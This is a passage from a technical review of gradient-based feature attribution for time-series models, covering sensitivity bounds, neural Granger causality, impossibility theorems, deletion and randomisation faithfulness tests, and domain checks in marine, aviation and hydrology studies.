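| | x_1 | x_2 |
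|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gradient | 1 | 6.4 |
| Mean squared gradient | 1 | 50 |
| Upper bound on share of variance | 122% | about 6,080% |
| Actual share of variance | 99.94% | 0.06% |
| Largest change it can make to the output | 1 | 0.02 |

The gradient ranking puts x_2 far ahead. Using more examples won't change this, because the slopes really are that steep. Scaling by the standard deviation won't change it either, because both inputs have the same standard deviation. The bound still holds, but it is about 100,000 times larger than the actual share of x_2.

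Morris's original method correctly ranks x_1 above x_2. With a step of 0.5, the elementary effect of x_2 is at most 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, compared with 1 for x_1. Kucherenko and Iooss consider the large step a drawback because it misses effects on much finer scales. Here it helps, because an effect that reverses every few thousandths of a unit hardly matters when the question is about realistic changes.

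The gradients themselves can also show when the slope at one point is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. For x_2, the signed slopes average about 0.008 and have a standard deviation of 7.1, which is hundreds of times the mean, so the effect of x_2 keeps changing direction. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025), which compares sensitivity methods, describes a common plot of the standard deviation of the effects against their mean absolute value. Gradient rankings of sequence models could use the same plot without computing more gradients.

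The ripples in the example are exaggerated. An analyst can check how strongly a trained network ripples by comparing the change in output that the slope predicts with the actual change after a realistic step in the input.

### Readings that move together

The independence assumption is a serious problem for sequence data, because a sensor's reading usually resembles the one a second earlier. Suppose a model outputs the average of 11,300 temperature readings, each normal with a variance of 1. Every slope is 1/11,300, so the squared slopes add up to 1/11,300. The output's variance equals this sum if the readings are independent. If all the readings rise and fall together, the output's variance is 1, which is 11,300 times the supposed upper bound.

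Adding absolute slopes works better here. They sum to 1, which matches the standard deviation of the output when all the readings move together. More generally, if a model is linear and its readings of one sensor share a standard deviation, the standard deviation of that sensor's contribution is at most its summed-gradient score times the standard deviation of a reading, however the readings are correlated. A low scaled score is therefore good evidence that a nearly linear model makes little use of a sensor's variation.

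It is not evidence that the sensor is unrelated to the output, since the model may rely on a duplicate of that sensor instead.

### Granger causality from gradients

Forecasting is better suited to causal conclusions, because the inputs come before the quantity the model predicts. Granger causality, which Granger proposed in 1969, requires the past of one series to improve forecasts of another beyond what the remaining information allows. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the classical test fits one model to the past of every series and a second that leaves out the possible cause. The analyst then tests whether the first fits significantly better.

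Neural versions can replace the second model with the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every forecast with respect to every past reading. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) defines series j as non-causal for series i if changing j's history never changes the prediction of i. In a differentiable network, this means the slope of i's forecast with respect to j's past readings is zero at every lag and for every possible input.

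Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*, train one network to forecast all the series and add a penalty on the Jacobian:

loss = forecast error + λ × (sum of absolute slopes)

The penalty pushes unneeded slopes towards zero, and λ sets its strength. After training, the Jacobian serves as the measure of each series' causal importance at each lag. In *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) average the absolute slopes over all lags and call the result causal strength. This is the summed-gradient score divided by the number of lags.

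If the slope for a series is zero at all lags and for all inputs, the network's forecast doesn't depend on that series. The series may still have an influence in reality. The network may get the same information from a duplicate sensor, or the penalty may have removed a weak effect.

The penalty also makes the sizes of the slopes hard to interpret. Suppose two independent series, each with a variance of 1, have true effects of 1 and 0.3 on a third. For a linear forecast with squared error, the fitted slopes are as follows.

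| Penalty strength λ | Slope of first series | Slope of second series |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |

The first effect looks 3.3 times as strong as the second without a penalty and 4.5 times as strong with a mild one. With a stronger penalty, the second effect disappears. Units, correlated inputs and ripples also distort these estimates, so a "causal strength" does not measure the size of an effect.

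In practice, unrelated series rarely score exactly zero. Liu and colleagues therefore scramble the timing of each series while preserving the strength of its rhythms, retrain the network on many scrambled datasets, and keep a link only if its score is unusually high compared with the scores from those datasets. Even in a formal test, simply plugging in a deep network can substantially bias the test statistic, according to *Deep learning based doubly robust test for Granger causality* (2025).

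On a simulated weather-like system with 40 variables, their method almost always scored true links above false ones, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On five simulated networks of 100 genes with only 210 time steps, the area was between 0.63 and 0.78. The method beat all seven competing methods on these networks, but a user would still find many false links near the top of the list.

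A further step leads from prediction to actual causes. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, prove that a past reading directly causes a later value exactly when the mean squared gradient of the log-probability of that value is above zero. If the noise is normal with constant variance, the gradient of the ideal forecast can take its place. The theorem needs four main assumptions:

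- no hidden factor creates a false dependence between a series and something that doesn't cause it
- no series affects another within the same time step
- the input window is long enough to include every cause
- effects do not cancel each other exactly

It is often doubtful that a feature causes the predicted outcome just because the model's prediction is sensitive to it. Suppose an unrecorded throttle change raises an engine's vibration after one second and its oil temperature after two. Vibration then helps the model forecast oil temperature and gets a nonzero gradient, although damping the vibration would not change the oil temperature.

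The theorem also concerns the true probability distribution, and it distinguishes only zero from nonzero slopes. A trained network has small nonzero slopes almost everywhere. To obtain a causal graph, Wang and colleagues rank the inputs for each target by a score related to gradient times input and keep the top k. This step relies on the order of the magnitudes, and the theorem guarantees nothing about that order.

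None of this applies directly to a fault classifier, because the fault usually precedes the readings that reveal it. A gradient is more likely to describe the real system when it is computed through equations that already describe the physics, as in the adjoint models of weather and ocean science.

### The case against flat importance scores

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a preprint from July 2026, argues from three premises that these scores can't explain a forecasting model as a whole. It calls a score "flat" if a method computes it for one reading at a time, either by taking a gradient or by averaging over the other readings.

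**A global explanation should recover the model's dependency graph.** An arrow in this graph connects a reading to a forecast if the forecast still depends on that reading once all the others are known. Recovering the graph is a reasonable goal for someone studying the dynamics a model has learned, but an engineer who only wants to know which sensors must stay accurate doesn't need it. The preprint limits the argument to forecasting, in contrast to classification, where it treats flat scores as the usual approach.

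To recover the graph, an explanation must meet two conditions. It must depend only on how the model behaves for inputs that can occur, so two models that agree on all such inputs get the same scores. It must also give a score of zero to any reading that adds no information once the others are known.

The second condition is a problem when readings are redundant. Suppose the second reading is always half the first, and the forecast is the second reading. Each reading adds no information once the other is known, so both must score zero, even though the forecast depends entirely on them. The preprint draws an arrow from the second reading in a similar case, but its own definition rules that arrow out.

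Flat methods break at least one of the conditions. The preprint tests this with two readings and three linear models. In the first model, the forecast depends only on the second reading, which is correlated with the first. In the second model, it depends on both. Plain gradients correctly gave the first reading 0.00 in the first model and 0.50 in the second. The preprint states that gradients fail to separate direct effects from effects that pass through another reading, but its own results contradict this.

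Gradients fail on the third model, which has the form

f = βx_2 + γ(x_2 − δx_1)

In the data, x_2 always equals δx_1, so the expression in brackets is always zero and this model gives the same forecasts as βx_2. But its slope for x_1 is −γδ, and plain gradients gave x_1 a score of 0.25 instead of zero. This violates the rule that models which agree on all possible inputs must get the same scores.

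As with the duplicated thermometers, though, the two models would behave differently if a sensor failed. An appendix to the preprint states that a nonzero average gradient proves that an arrow exists. The third model contradicts this, but the counterexample depends on the readings being perfectly redundant. The statement is true for smooth models when every reading can vary slightly on its own.

Part of the problem remains when a little noise is added. Let γ and δ both be 0.5, and let x_2 differ from δx_1 by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The arrow from x_1 now exists, so the gradient should be nonzero. But the term in brackets changes the forecast by only about 0.005, while the slope for x_1 is still −0.25. As with the ripple, the gradient correctly indicates a dependence but is a poor measure of its size.

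The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because the preprint attributes the problem to how the scores are computed, not to the use of one number per reading. Dynamask, an existing method, also assigns one number to each reading, by learning which readings it can blur without affecting the forecast. It gave the correct result for all three models, although its score for the one real arrow from the first reading was only 0.01. Two other methods, which replace readings with realistic values, missed that arrow.

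The preprint proposes replacing flat lists with a table indexed by source series, target series and lag, but leaves open how to fill it in while meeting both conditions. A forecasting network's Jacobian already has this shape. Summing its entries over time discards the lags, and summing the forecasts before differentiating discards the targets, so an analyst can avoid part of the problem by doing neither.

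### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves its main theorem for attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its function would get alone. People sometimes describe the result too broadly. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

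SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them or the summed-gradient score.

The theorem covers questions about how the model responds near one input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, no test that uses only a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to answer these questions better than random guessing.

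Models with one feature show why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0). Two models can both output 1 at the baseline and 2 at the input, with one still rising at the input and the other falling after an earlier peak. Both get an attribution of 1, but their gradients at the input have opposite signs, which shows that raising the feature slightly would increase one output and decrease the other.

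This is a worst-case result that allows for models that bend sharply between the baseline and the input. The problem mostly disappears for a nearly linear model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that methods with these properties, if they also ignore irrelevant features, give gradient times the change in the input, plus a remainder that depends on the model's curvature.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient correctly identifies whether a model is sensitive to a feature, for small enough changes. How small depends on the model. In the ripple example, the slope is reliable only for changes well below 0.001. So even though the theorem does not cover gradients, they can be relied on only for the most local of the four claims.

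The experiments support this. The researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. They tested how well each attribution method predicted whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. None of the datasets were time series.

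To address this, they decide exactly which change matters and run the model many times. For ten features and a model whose slopes never exceed 1, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. The test produces no false positives and detects over 90% of real sensitivities. In the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the same guarantee is infeasible for the 190,000 separate readings of an average flight.

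## Tests that remove inputs or randomise the model

Anyone who can run the model can test a ranking's faithfulness without an expert. One approach is to remove the top-ranked inputs and measure how much the output changes, either in the same model or in one retrained without them. Another is to randomise the model and check whether the ranking changes.

### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked input with a filler value, then the next highest, and so on, recording the output after each step. An insertion test starts with every input replaced by filler and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, the output should change early in both tests.

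Removing almost any input disturbs a model, so the result needs a comparison, usually with removal in random order. The ranking passes if removing inputs in ranked order lowers the output faster than removing them in random order.

Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, used a strict input-removal test on a forecasting model. They replaced the top-ranked past readings with the dataset's mean. A ranking succeeded at a forecast step only if this moved the forecast by at least a minimum amount, and by clearly more than replacing random or bottom-ranked readings did. Integrated gradients succeeded at 49% to 84% of forecast steps, depending on the dataset, and random rankings at 7% to 17%.

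Deleting the bottom-ranked readings can reveal a problem that is missed when top-ranked deletion is compared only with random deletion. On one dataset, deleting the readings with the most attention disturbed the forecast twice as much as deleting random ones, but deleting those with the least attention disturbed it even more. Neighbouring readings may get similar attention weights, so deleting from either end of the ranking removes a whole stretch of history. Random deletion leaves neighbours that contain nearly the same information.

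A correct ranking can also fail a removal test. Removing one sensor may have little effect if another carries the same information, and the effects of features that raise the output and features that lower it can cancel when they are removed together. Passing the test does not guarantee a good ranking either. In the 2020 synthetic benchmark, the methods that produced the steepest drops in accuracy were often the worst at identifying the informative cells.

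### The filler value

The choice of filler can determine the result. Suppose a fault logit equals 0.01 × temperature + vibration, and a flight has a temperature of 900 and a vibration of 3.

| Filler | Filler values | Drop without temperature | Drop without vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 and 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Training average | 880 and 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Healthy flight in the same conditions | 840 and 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

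The gradient ranks vibration first, with a slope of 1 compared with 0.01. Deletion gives the same ranking only when the removed values are replaced with the training average.

In a linear model, replacing a reading with a filler value lowers the output by the slope times the difference between the two. Deletion therefore measures something close to gradient times input, with the filler as the baseline. A plain gradient leaves out that difference, so it is at a disadvantage in any deletion test.

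Fillers can also create inputs unlike the training data, such as an engine at zero degrees or a signal that goes flat for ten seconds. The output may then change because the input is strange, not because the deleted reading mattered. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) consider deleting a measurement from a hospital record, replacing it with the variable's median, or replacing it with the same patient's nearest other value. They prefer the last method because it is the most realistic.

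With this filler, deleting the measurements ranked highest by integrated gradients changed predictions by an average of 0.031 to 0.067 across five models, compared with 0.002 to 0.007 for random rankings. Temporal saliency rescaling did slightly better on all five. Integrated gradients had an advantage, because the team tried two baselines for them and kept the one that scored better on faithfulness.

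In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of removing evidence. They divided signals into stretches, such as the separate waves of a heartbeat, and scored each stretch's importance to convolutional classifiers on six datasets. One method replaces a stretch with a simple substitute, which can look unrealistic. The other uses a statistical model to generate a plausible stretch that fits its surroundings. The score is the rank correlation between a stretch's importance and the classifier's response to its removal, so a random ranking should average about zero.

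The study tested gradient times input and integrated gradients, but not plain gradients.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients, spliced | Integrated gradients, generated | Gradient times input, spliced | Gradient times input, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 0.568 | −0.288 | 0.530 | −0.293 |
| Synthetic signals with static facts | 0.358 | 0.526 | 0.309 | 0.598 |
| Single heartbeats | 0.426 | 0.518 | 0.266 | 0.427 |
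| Heart recordings with age and sex | 0.406 | 0.317 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Engine sensor | 0.311 | 0.077 | 0.265 | 0.047 |
| Semiconductor sensor | 0.081 | 0.007 | −0.266 | 0.113 |

On the first dataset, integrated gradients scored best of all methods with spliced replacements but had a negative score with generated ones. The study's own method did the opposite, scoring −0.184 with spliced replacements and 0.872 with generated ones. It has an advantage in the test with generated replacements because it computes importance using the same generator, just as methods that splice have an advantage in the splicing test.

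The generated version isn't necessarily more trustworthy. Menadjiev and colleagues checked their generator on two of the datasets and found that it fitted the synthetic signals worse than the heartbeats. The reversal occurred on the synthetic signals, where the "plausible" replacements were therefore doubtful.

### Retraining without the removed inputs

Retraining avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. In 2019 Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Kim proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR. They replaced the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch, and measured its accuracy. A ranking passes if accuracy falls further than it does when random pixels are replaced.

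Plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings. Only two methods clearly did better. Both add noise to each image many times, then either average the squared gradients or take the gradients' variance. The images were also highly redundant. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a retrained network still correctly classified about 63% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection.

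ROAR retrains the network, so it no longer tests the one that the ranking describes. If a model uses only the first of the two duplicated thermometers, the gradient correctly ranks that thermometer first. But a model retrained without it uses the second and loses no accuracy, so the correct ranking fails the test. A ranking can also pass by listing informative sensors that the original model ignores. ROAR is therefore better evidence about which inputs contain irreplaceable information than about which inputs a particular model uses.

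Removing different inputs from each example can also leave gaps in different places for different classes, and the new network can then learn to recognise the classes from the gaps. Removing the same sensors from every flight avoids this, as in the aviation study by Wei and colleagues, which cut the number of sensors from 23 to 15.

A compromise is to train one model on examples with random gaps, so that test inputs with missing values resemble its training data. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues did this for time series in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (2023). They compared six attribution methods, including integrated gradients but not plain gradients, and added a synthetic dataset whose informative features they knew.

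Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, use one model to compute the attributions and another to test them by deleting inputs. The first is trained normally. The second has the same architecture but is trained on histories in which each step has a 5% chance of being blank. The models predict whether someone will watch a short video for at least 18 seconds, or which film they will choose next.

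The team sorted the steps in each test history by importance into 20 groups, blanked one group at a time, and averaged the predicted probability over all the histories. They then correlated the average importance of each group with the average probability after its removal. A perfect score is −1, because removing the most important steps should leave the lowest probability.

| Task | Integrated gradients | Random ranking |
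|---|---|---|
| Short videos, 100 steps | −0.972 | −0.071 |
| Short videos, 1,000 steps | −0.908 | +0.064 |
| Films, 200 steps | −0.952 | −0.012 |

These results are for a convolutional network, and the benchmark did not include plain gradients. The test can also detect bad rankings, since a ranking based on attention weights in a transformer scored +0.930 on the shorter video histories.

The near-perfect scores for integrated gradients have several limits. The method uses zero as its baseline and the test replaces deleted inputs with zero, so both define "absent" in the same way. The correlation uses averages over more than 50,000 histories, which hide errors in individual histories. Because the team deletes inputs from a different model, a high score partly reflects what any model trained on the task would use.

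Training with random gaps doesn't expose the model to every deletion either. In the film task, integrated gradients assigned much of the importance to the last ten films, and each group contains ten steps. If the top group were those ten films, the chance that training removed all of them from a given history would be 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

### Randomising the weights or labels

Deletion tests check whether the ranking matches the model's behaviour, while randomisation tests check whether it depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo and others introduced the randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which have no real pattern to learn,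 so the networks had to memorise the examples.

A method passes this test if its map changes substantially when the model's weights are randomised. Plain gradients passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its maps barely changed when the later layers were randomised. Maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients often still showed the outline of the object, because multiplying by the pixels puts the outline into the map regardless of the weights.

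Passing only means that the map changed. A method that returned new random numbers each time would also pass.

An attribution method can fail a randomisation test for reasons other than a flaw in the method. Yona and Greenfeld showed in 2021 that the outcome depends on the data, as Löffler, Lai and colleagues report in *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), so the test shouldn't be the only basis for choosing between methods. If every image shows a white object on a black background, gradient times input is zero on the background whatever the weights are, so the map will always resemble the object. The architecture can have a similar effect, as with the U-shaped gradients that Chowdhury found in an untrained language model.

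Löffler and colleagues adapted the test to time series by averaging the similarity between the original and new maps over all the randomised layers. They used it as one of six measures for comparing nine methods, and no method was consistently best on all six.

For a feature ranking, the simplest version is to compute the scores for the trained and randomised networks and correlate the two rankings. Scaling can cause a misleading failure, because the standard deviations can determine both rankings even when the gradients change. In the worked example for the summed-gradient score, features a, b and c had standard deviations of 1, 4 and 0.5, and the scaled ranking was b, a, c. If random weights gave all three features a summed gradient of 1, their scaled scores would be 1, 4 and 0.5, which gives the same ranking. Reporting the test with and without scaling shows this effect.

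### Plain gradients against random rankings

Two studies from 2026 tested plain gradients. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) ranked the words in language model prompts by plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, and compared these rankings with random ones.

The deletion test removed 5% of the tokens at a time, and the insertion test restored 5% at a time. Both measured how often the answer differed from the original. A faithful ranking should give a high rate for deletion and a low rate for insertion. The table shows the results for plain gradients.

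| Model and task | Deletion, gradient | Deletion, random | Insertion, gradient | Insertion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, long film reviews | 0.168 | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.172 |
| Llama, one-sentence reviews | 0.274 | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Llama, yes-or-no questions | 0.296 | 0.229 | 0.100 | 0.209 |
| Mistral, long film reviews | 0.190 | 0.189 | 0.106 | 0.185 |
| Mistral, one-sentence reviews | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.209 | 0.265 |
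| Mistral, yes-or-no questions | 0.306 | 0.234 | 0.104 | 0.223 |

Plain gradients beat random rankings in every insertion test, but in the deletion tests they clearly did so only on the yes-or-no questions. Redundancy is a likely reason, at least for the long reviews. A few words of praise are enough to restore a positive prediction, but deleting them leaves many others in place. Gradient times input and integrated gradients also beat random rankings on both tests when results are averaged over the three tasks.

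Huang and Chan also found a flaw in an existing test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. On the long reviews, random scores beat plain gradients, 0.132 to 0.087. But the random scores were larger on average, so the test kept about 80 words with them and 21 with plain gradients.

The corrected version rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. With this change, random rankings came last on average on all three models tested when the high-scoring words were kept. On the two smaller models, plain gradients scored 0.500 and 0.467, while random rankings scored 0.427 and 0.365.

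When the high-scoring words were removed instead, the advantage was unreliable. Plain gradients scored 0.878 against 0.779 on one of the smaller models, but 0.490 against 0.499 on the other. The lead on the first model shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04 without the yes-or-no questions, whose scores were much larger than those of the other tasks.

The other study, by Tiwari and colleagues, ranks features inside a language model. The 16,384 candidate features came from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers instructed the model to answer falsely when judging factual statements. They then deleted features 16 at a time by subtracting their contributions, and counted how often the answer switched between "True" and "False".

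| Deleted features | Answers switched |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.8% |
| Largest mean absolute gradient | 5.4% |
| Most aligned with a truth probe | 6.1% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Chosen using the probe and the features' activity | 17.6% |

The probe is a linear classifier that predicts from the model's activity whether a statement is true. Selecting features by plain gradients worked almost seven times better than selecting them at random, but it was far from finding the most influential features.

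Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a feature with a large gradient may push the answer the wrong way, be nearly inactive, or have that gradient in a direction the model's activity never takes. Deletion sets a feature's activity to zero, so its effect is roughly the feature's gradient times its activity, and deleting an inactive feature changes little even if its gradient is huge. Gradient size was almost uncorrelated with average activity (0.07). The study did not test gradient times activity, which would have shown how much of the shortfall inactivity explains.

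Opposing effects also appeared when the researchers deleted more of the features that ranked high on both lists. The share of switched answers rose to 31% when they deleted 96 features, then fell to 10% when they deleted all 126, because the last 30 pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how closely each attribution method matches the way the test removes inputs. Integrated gradients did best in the recommendation benchmark, where their baseline was also the filler (the value that replaces removed inputs), but lost their lead on synthetic signals when the filler changed. Plain gradients have no baseline, so they can match a deletion test only if the readings differ from the filler by similar amounts.

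How well gradients appear to perform also depends on the standard of comparison. In the truth experiment, they compare well with random features but poorly with features chosen with knowledge of their activity. A high correlation is also easier to achieve across 20 group averages than within each signal, because averaging removes most of the noise.

Redundancy makes deletion and insertion tests give different results, even for the same ranking on the same model. These four studies ranked time steps, stretches of signal, words or internal features. None ranked measured features by gradients summed over time, so their results, good or bad, do not carry over directly to a ranking of engine sensors.

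### A test for feature rankings

A list of sensors needs a test that removes whole sensors. For the engine model with 17 features, it could work as follows.

1. Choose the filler before looking at the ranking. A good option is the same sensor's record from a healthy flight, aligned by altitude and throttle setting. This preserves the sensor's normal behaviour over time.
2. Replace the features one after another in ranked order. After each replacement, record the difference between the logits of the originally reported class and the healthy class. Average these values over all the steps.
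3. Do the same for at least 100 random orders. This takes 1,700 runs per flight.
4. Rank the features by occlusion, using the same filler, and run step 2 on that ranking as well.
5. Train the model with several seeds, repeat the test for each, and correlate the gradient rankings between seeds.

Suppose a smaller model has four features and a logit difference of 4. Removing the features one at a time lowers the logit difference by 3, 2, 1 and 0, and removing several together lowers it by the sum of their individual effects.

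| Order of removal | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: A, B, C, D | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Gradient: B, A, D, C | 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Average of all random orders | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.25 |

Compared with random order, the gradient ranking lowers the average by 0.75 and occlusion lowers it by 1.25, so the gradient ranking achieves 60% of the possible improvement. In a real model, it also helps to count how many random orders give a lower average than the gradient ranking. If 20 of 100 do, the ranking has little support.

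The rank correlation between the two lists is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. In the example, each rank differs by 1, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. For 17 features, the correlations between unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of 0.25, so a single correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

Occlusion is a useful but imperfect reference. Like the gradient, it can miss redundant sensors, and replacing one sensor while its neighbours still show the fault creates an unusual flight. Replacing correlated sensors as a group helps with both problems. Starting from the healthy flight and restoring the original features in ranked order can also reveal sensors that deletion misses.

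Ten seeds give 45 pairwise correlations between rankings, and the analyst should report their range as well as their average. If every ranking passes the deletion test on its own model but the rankings disagree, the models may rely on different sensors, as with the duplicated thermometers.

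## How domain experts check rankings against known dynamics

Removal and randomisation tests need only the model. Domain experts often test a ranking against what they already know about the system behind the data. They check whether the top features are ones that should matter, whether the time lags fit the speed of the processes involved, and whether the ranking changes as it should with the season or the operating conditions. A match is weaker evidence if a wrong ranking could easily have matched too.

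### Plankton in the English Channel

In *Deep learning model emulators for marine biogeochemistry forecasting from days to decades*, Skákala, Higgs and Moffat (2026) trained an LSTM to imitate a simulator of plankton, nutrients and oxygen at a monitoring station off Plymouth. Its input is 28 features over 30 days. Eight describe the weather and the water, including sunlight, wind, sea surface temperature and the depth of the mixed layer, the upper water stirred by wind and cooling. The other 20 describe the biology and chemistry, and the network predicts their values for the next day. These outputs are continuous, so the team could differentiate a predicted concentration directly.

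For every forecast date, the researchers computed the absolute gradient for each feature on each day of the window and kept each feature's largest value. They had standardised all the inputs, so the gradients share a common scale.

For the surface chlorophyll of diatoms, the dominant algae at this station, the top-ranked feature was its own recent values, followed by the recent chlorophyll values of another group of algae. Sea surface temperature and mixed-layer depth ranked highest among the physical inputs. Skákala and colleagues think the network uses temperature as a stand-in for the season and mixed-layer depth to predict when each year's spring bloom will occur, which varies by two to three weeks.

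They also estimated the model's memory from how quickly the average gradient falls with increasing lag. The estimate was about one week for surface diatoms and closer to two weeks for oxygen at the sea bed. Marine scientists would expect this difference, since deep water changes more slowly than the surface.

The estimate of the LSTM's memory doesn't measure how long a disturbance lasts in the sea. The simulator computes each new state from the current one and the weather, so a network that received the complete state would need little more than the latest day's readings. The LSTM receives only 20 variables, while the simulator tracks 52 at each of 100 depths. Older readings can make up for some of the missing information, so the LSTM's memory could change if the team added or removed variables. Gradients can also fade while the information survives, so the team needs to check the estimate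 by changing the older readings and rerunning the model.

The team then compared the ranking with three theories of why spring blooms start. Under the critical depth theory, a bloom starts when the mixed layer becomes shallow enough for the algae to get sufficient light. Under the critical turbulence theory, weaker mixing is enough, even in a deep layer. The third theory centres on grazing by zooplankton, which the team considers an unlikely explanation because zooplankton in the simulation increase only well after the algae do. That argument doesn't involve gradients. Because mixed-layer depth ranked above the atmospheric inputs, the team finds the critical depth theory arguably more consistent with the model, but advises caution.

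Caution is warranted because turbulence is not among the inputs. Wind stirs the water, but much of its effect on the algae comes through the mixed-layer depth, which the gradient for wind holds fixed. Wind could therefore rank low even if it determined when blooms start. The scores also lack signs. Signed gradients for the weeks before the spring bloom would be a sharper test of the critical depth theory, which predicts that a shallower mixed layer should increase the algae during that period. The team adds that the relative ranks of the biological inputs need careful interpretation because those inputs are often highly correlated.

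### Choosing sensors for a light aircraft

In the aviation study, Wei and colleagues used physical knowledge to change what they did with the ranking. Their model used data from a flight school's Cessna 172 aircraft to sort faulty flights into 19 types of fault. They chose sensors by combining three scores. The first was the average absolute gradient of the loss. The second was mutual information, which measures how much a sensor's mean, spread, maximum and minimum reveal about the fault. The third came from a network module that learns to amplify or weaken each sensor's signal.

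The team then compared the three scores, applied their own physical reasoning to make the final choice, and removed eight of the 23 sensors.

| Removed sensors | Reason |
|---|---|
| Left and right fuel quantity | High mutual information but low gradients and learned weights; fuel use reflects the length of the flight |
| Engine speed | Too little information by all three scores |
| Outside air temperature | No direct causal link to engine faults; its high mutual information may come from the season |
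| Airspeed, vertical speed, altitude, normal acceleration | Reflect the flight more than the engine; consequences of faults, not causes |

Accuracy rose from 69.69% to 77.58% with the remaining 15 sensors. The comparison tests the whole procedure, so it can't show how much the gradients contributed. To measure that, the team would need to select 15 sensors by each score alone, by physical reasoning alone, and at random, then train a model on each set several times.

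The published scores are also inconsistent. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so its average over the fault types can't exceed the midpoint between average precision and average recall. For the 15 sensors, that midpoint is 76.39%, but the reported average F1 is 78.23%. For all 23 sensors, the two values are 64.39% and 69.58%. Some of these numbers must be wrong or averaged differently.

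The causal argument is also questionable, because a fault classifier works by recognising the consequences of faults. The team kept cylinder temperatures, which are also consequences. Keeping only causes would suit fault prevention rather than detection. Outside air temperature may also be useful as a suppressor variable.

After training a smaller model on the 15 sensors, the team ranked the sensors for each fault using input gradients, integrated gradients and two other methods. Battery current ranked highly for nearly every fault, which they consider physically sensible because current reflects the load on the engine. In a Cessna 172, however, battery current depends largely on charging and on which electrical equipment is switched on, and the ignition has its own power source, so an engineer could also have explained a low ranking.

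The results for the engine baffles, panels that direct cooling air over the cylinders, are harder to explain. Cylinder temperatures should stand out when baffle screws are missing or loose, but the only sensor in the top five of all four methods was a voltage. The ranking may be wrong, or it may correctly describe a model that has learned something other than the fault. For example, the team split the data by flight, so if the same aircraft appeared in both training and test data, the model could have learned to recognise its electrical system. The bearing classifiers described earlier used a similar shortcut.

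Wei and colleagues also argue that the attributions independently confirm their choice of sensors, because the important sensors overlap heavily with the 15 they had selected. But this model received only those 15, so the attributions could not have shown that any of the eight removed sensors was important.

Nobin (2026), in *Explainable spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, reports a check with a similar weakness. The model forecasts air pollution in 12 cities in Bangladesh and passes information between them according to a fixed map of distances. Nobin measured each city's influence on the others by occlusion, and the results correlated with the map at 0.928. Nobin presents this as evidence that the map is realistic, but the model uses the map's weights to mix the cities' readings, so the measured influence would probably resemble any map built into it. Forecast accuracy is better evidence,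 since forecasts were more accurate with the distance map than with maps based on wind or learned from the data.

### Rain, snow and rivers

A check is more informative when the known dynamics imply different rankings under different conditions. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, compared two American river basins, one where 56% of precipitation falls at temperatures below freezing and one with no snow. For each basin, they trained a small LSTM to predict the day's river flow from 365 days of rainfall, sunlight, vapour pressure, and minimum and maximum temperature.

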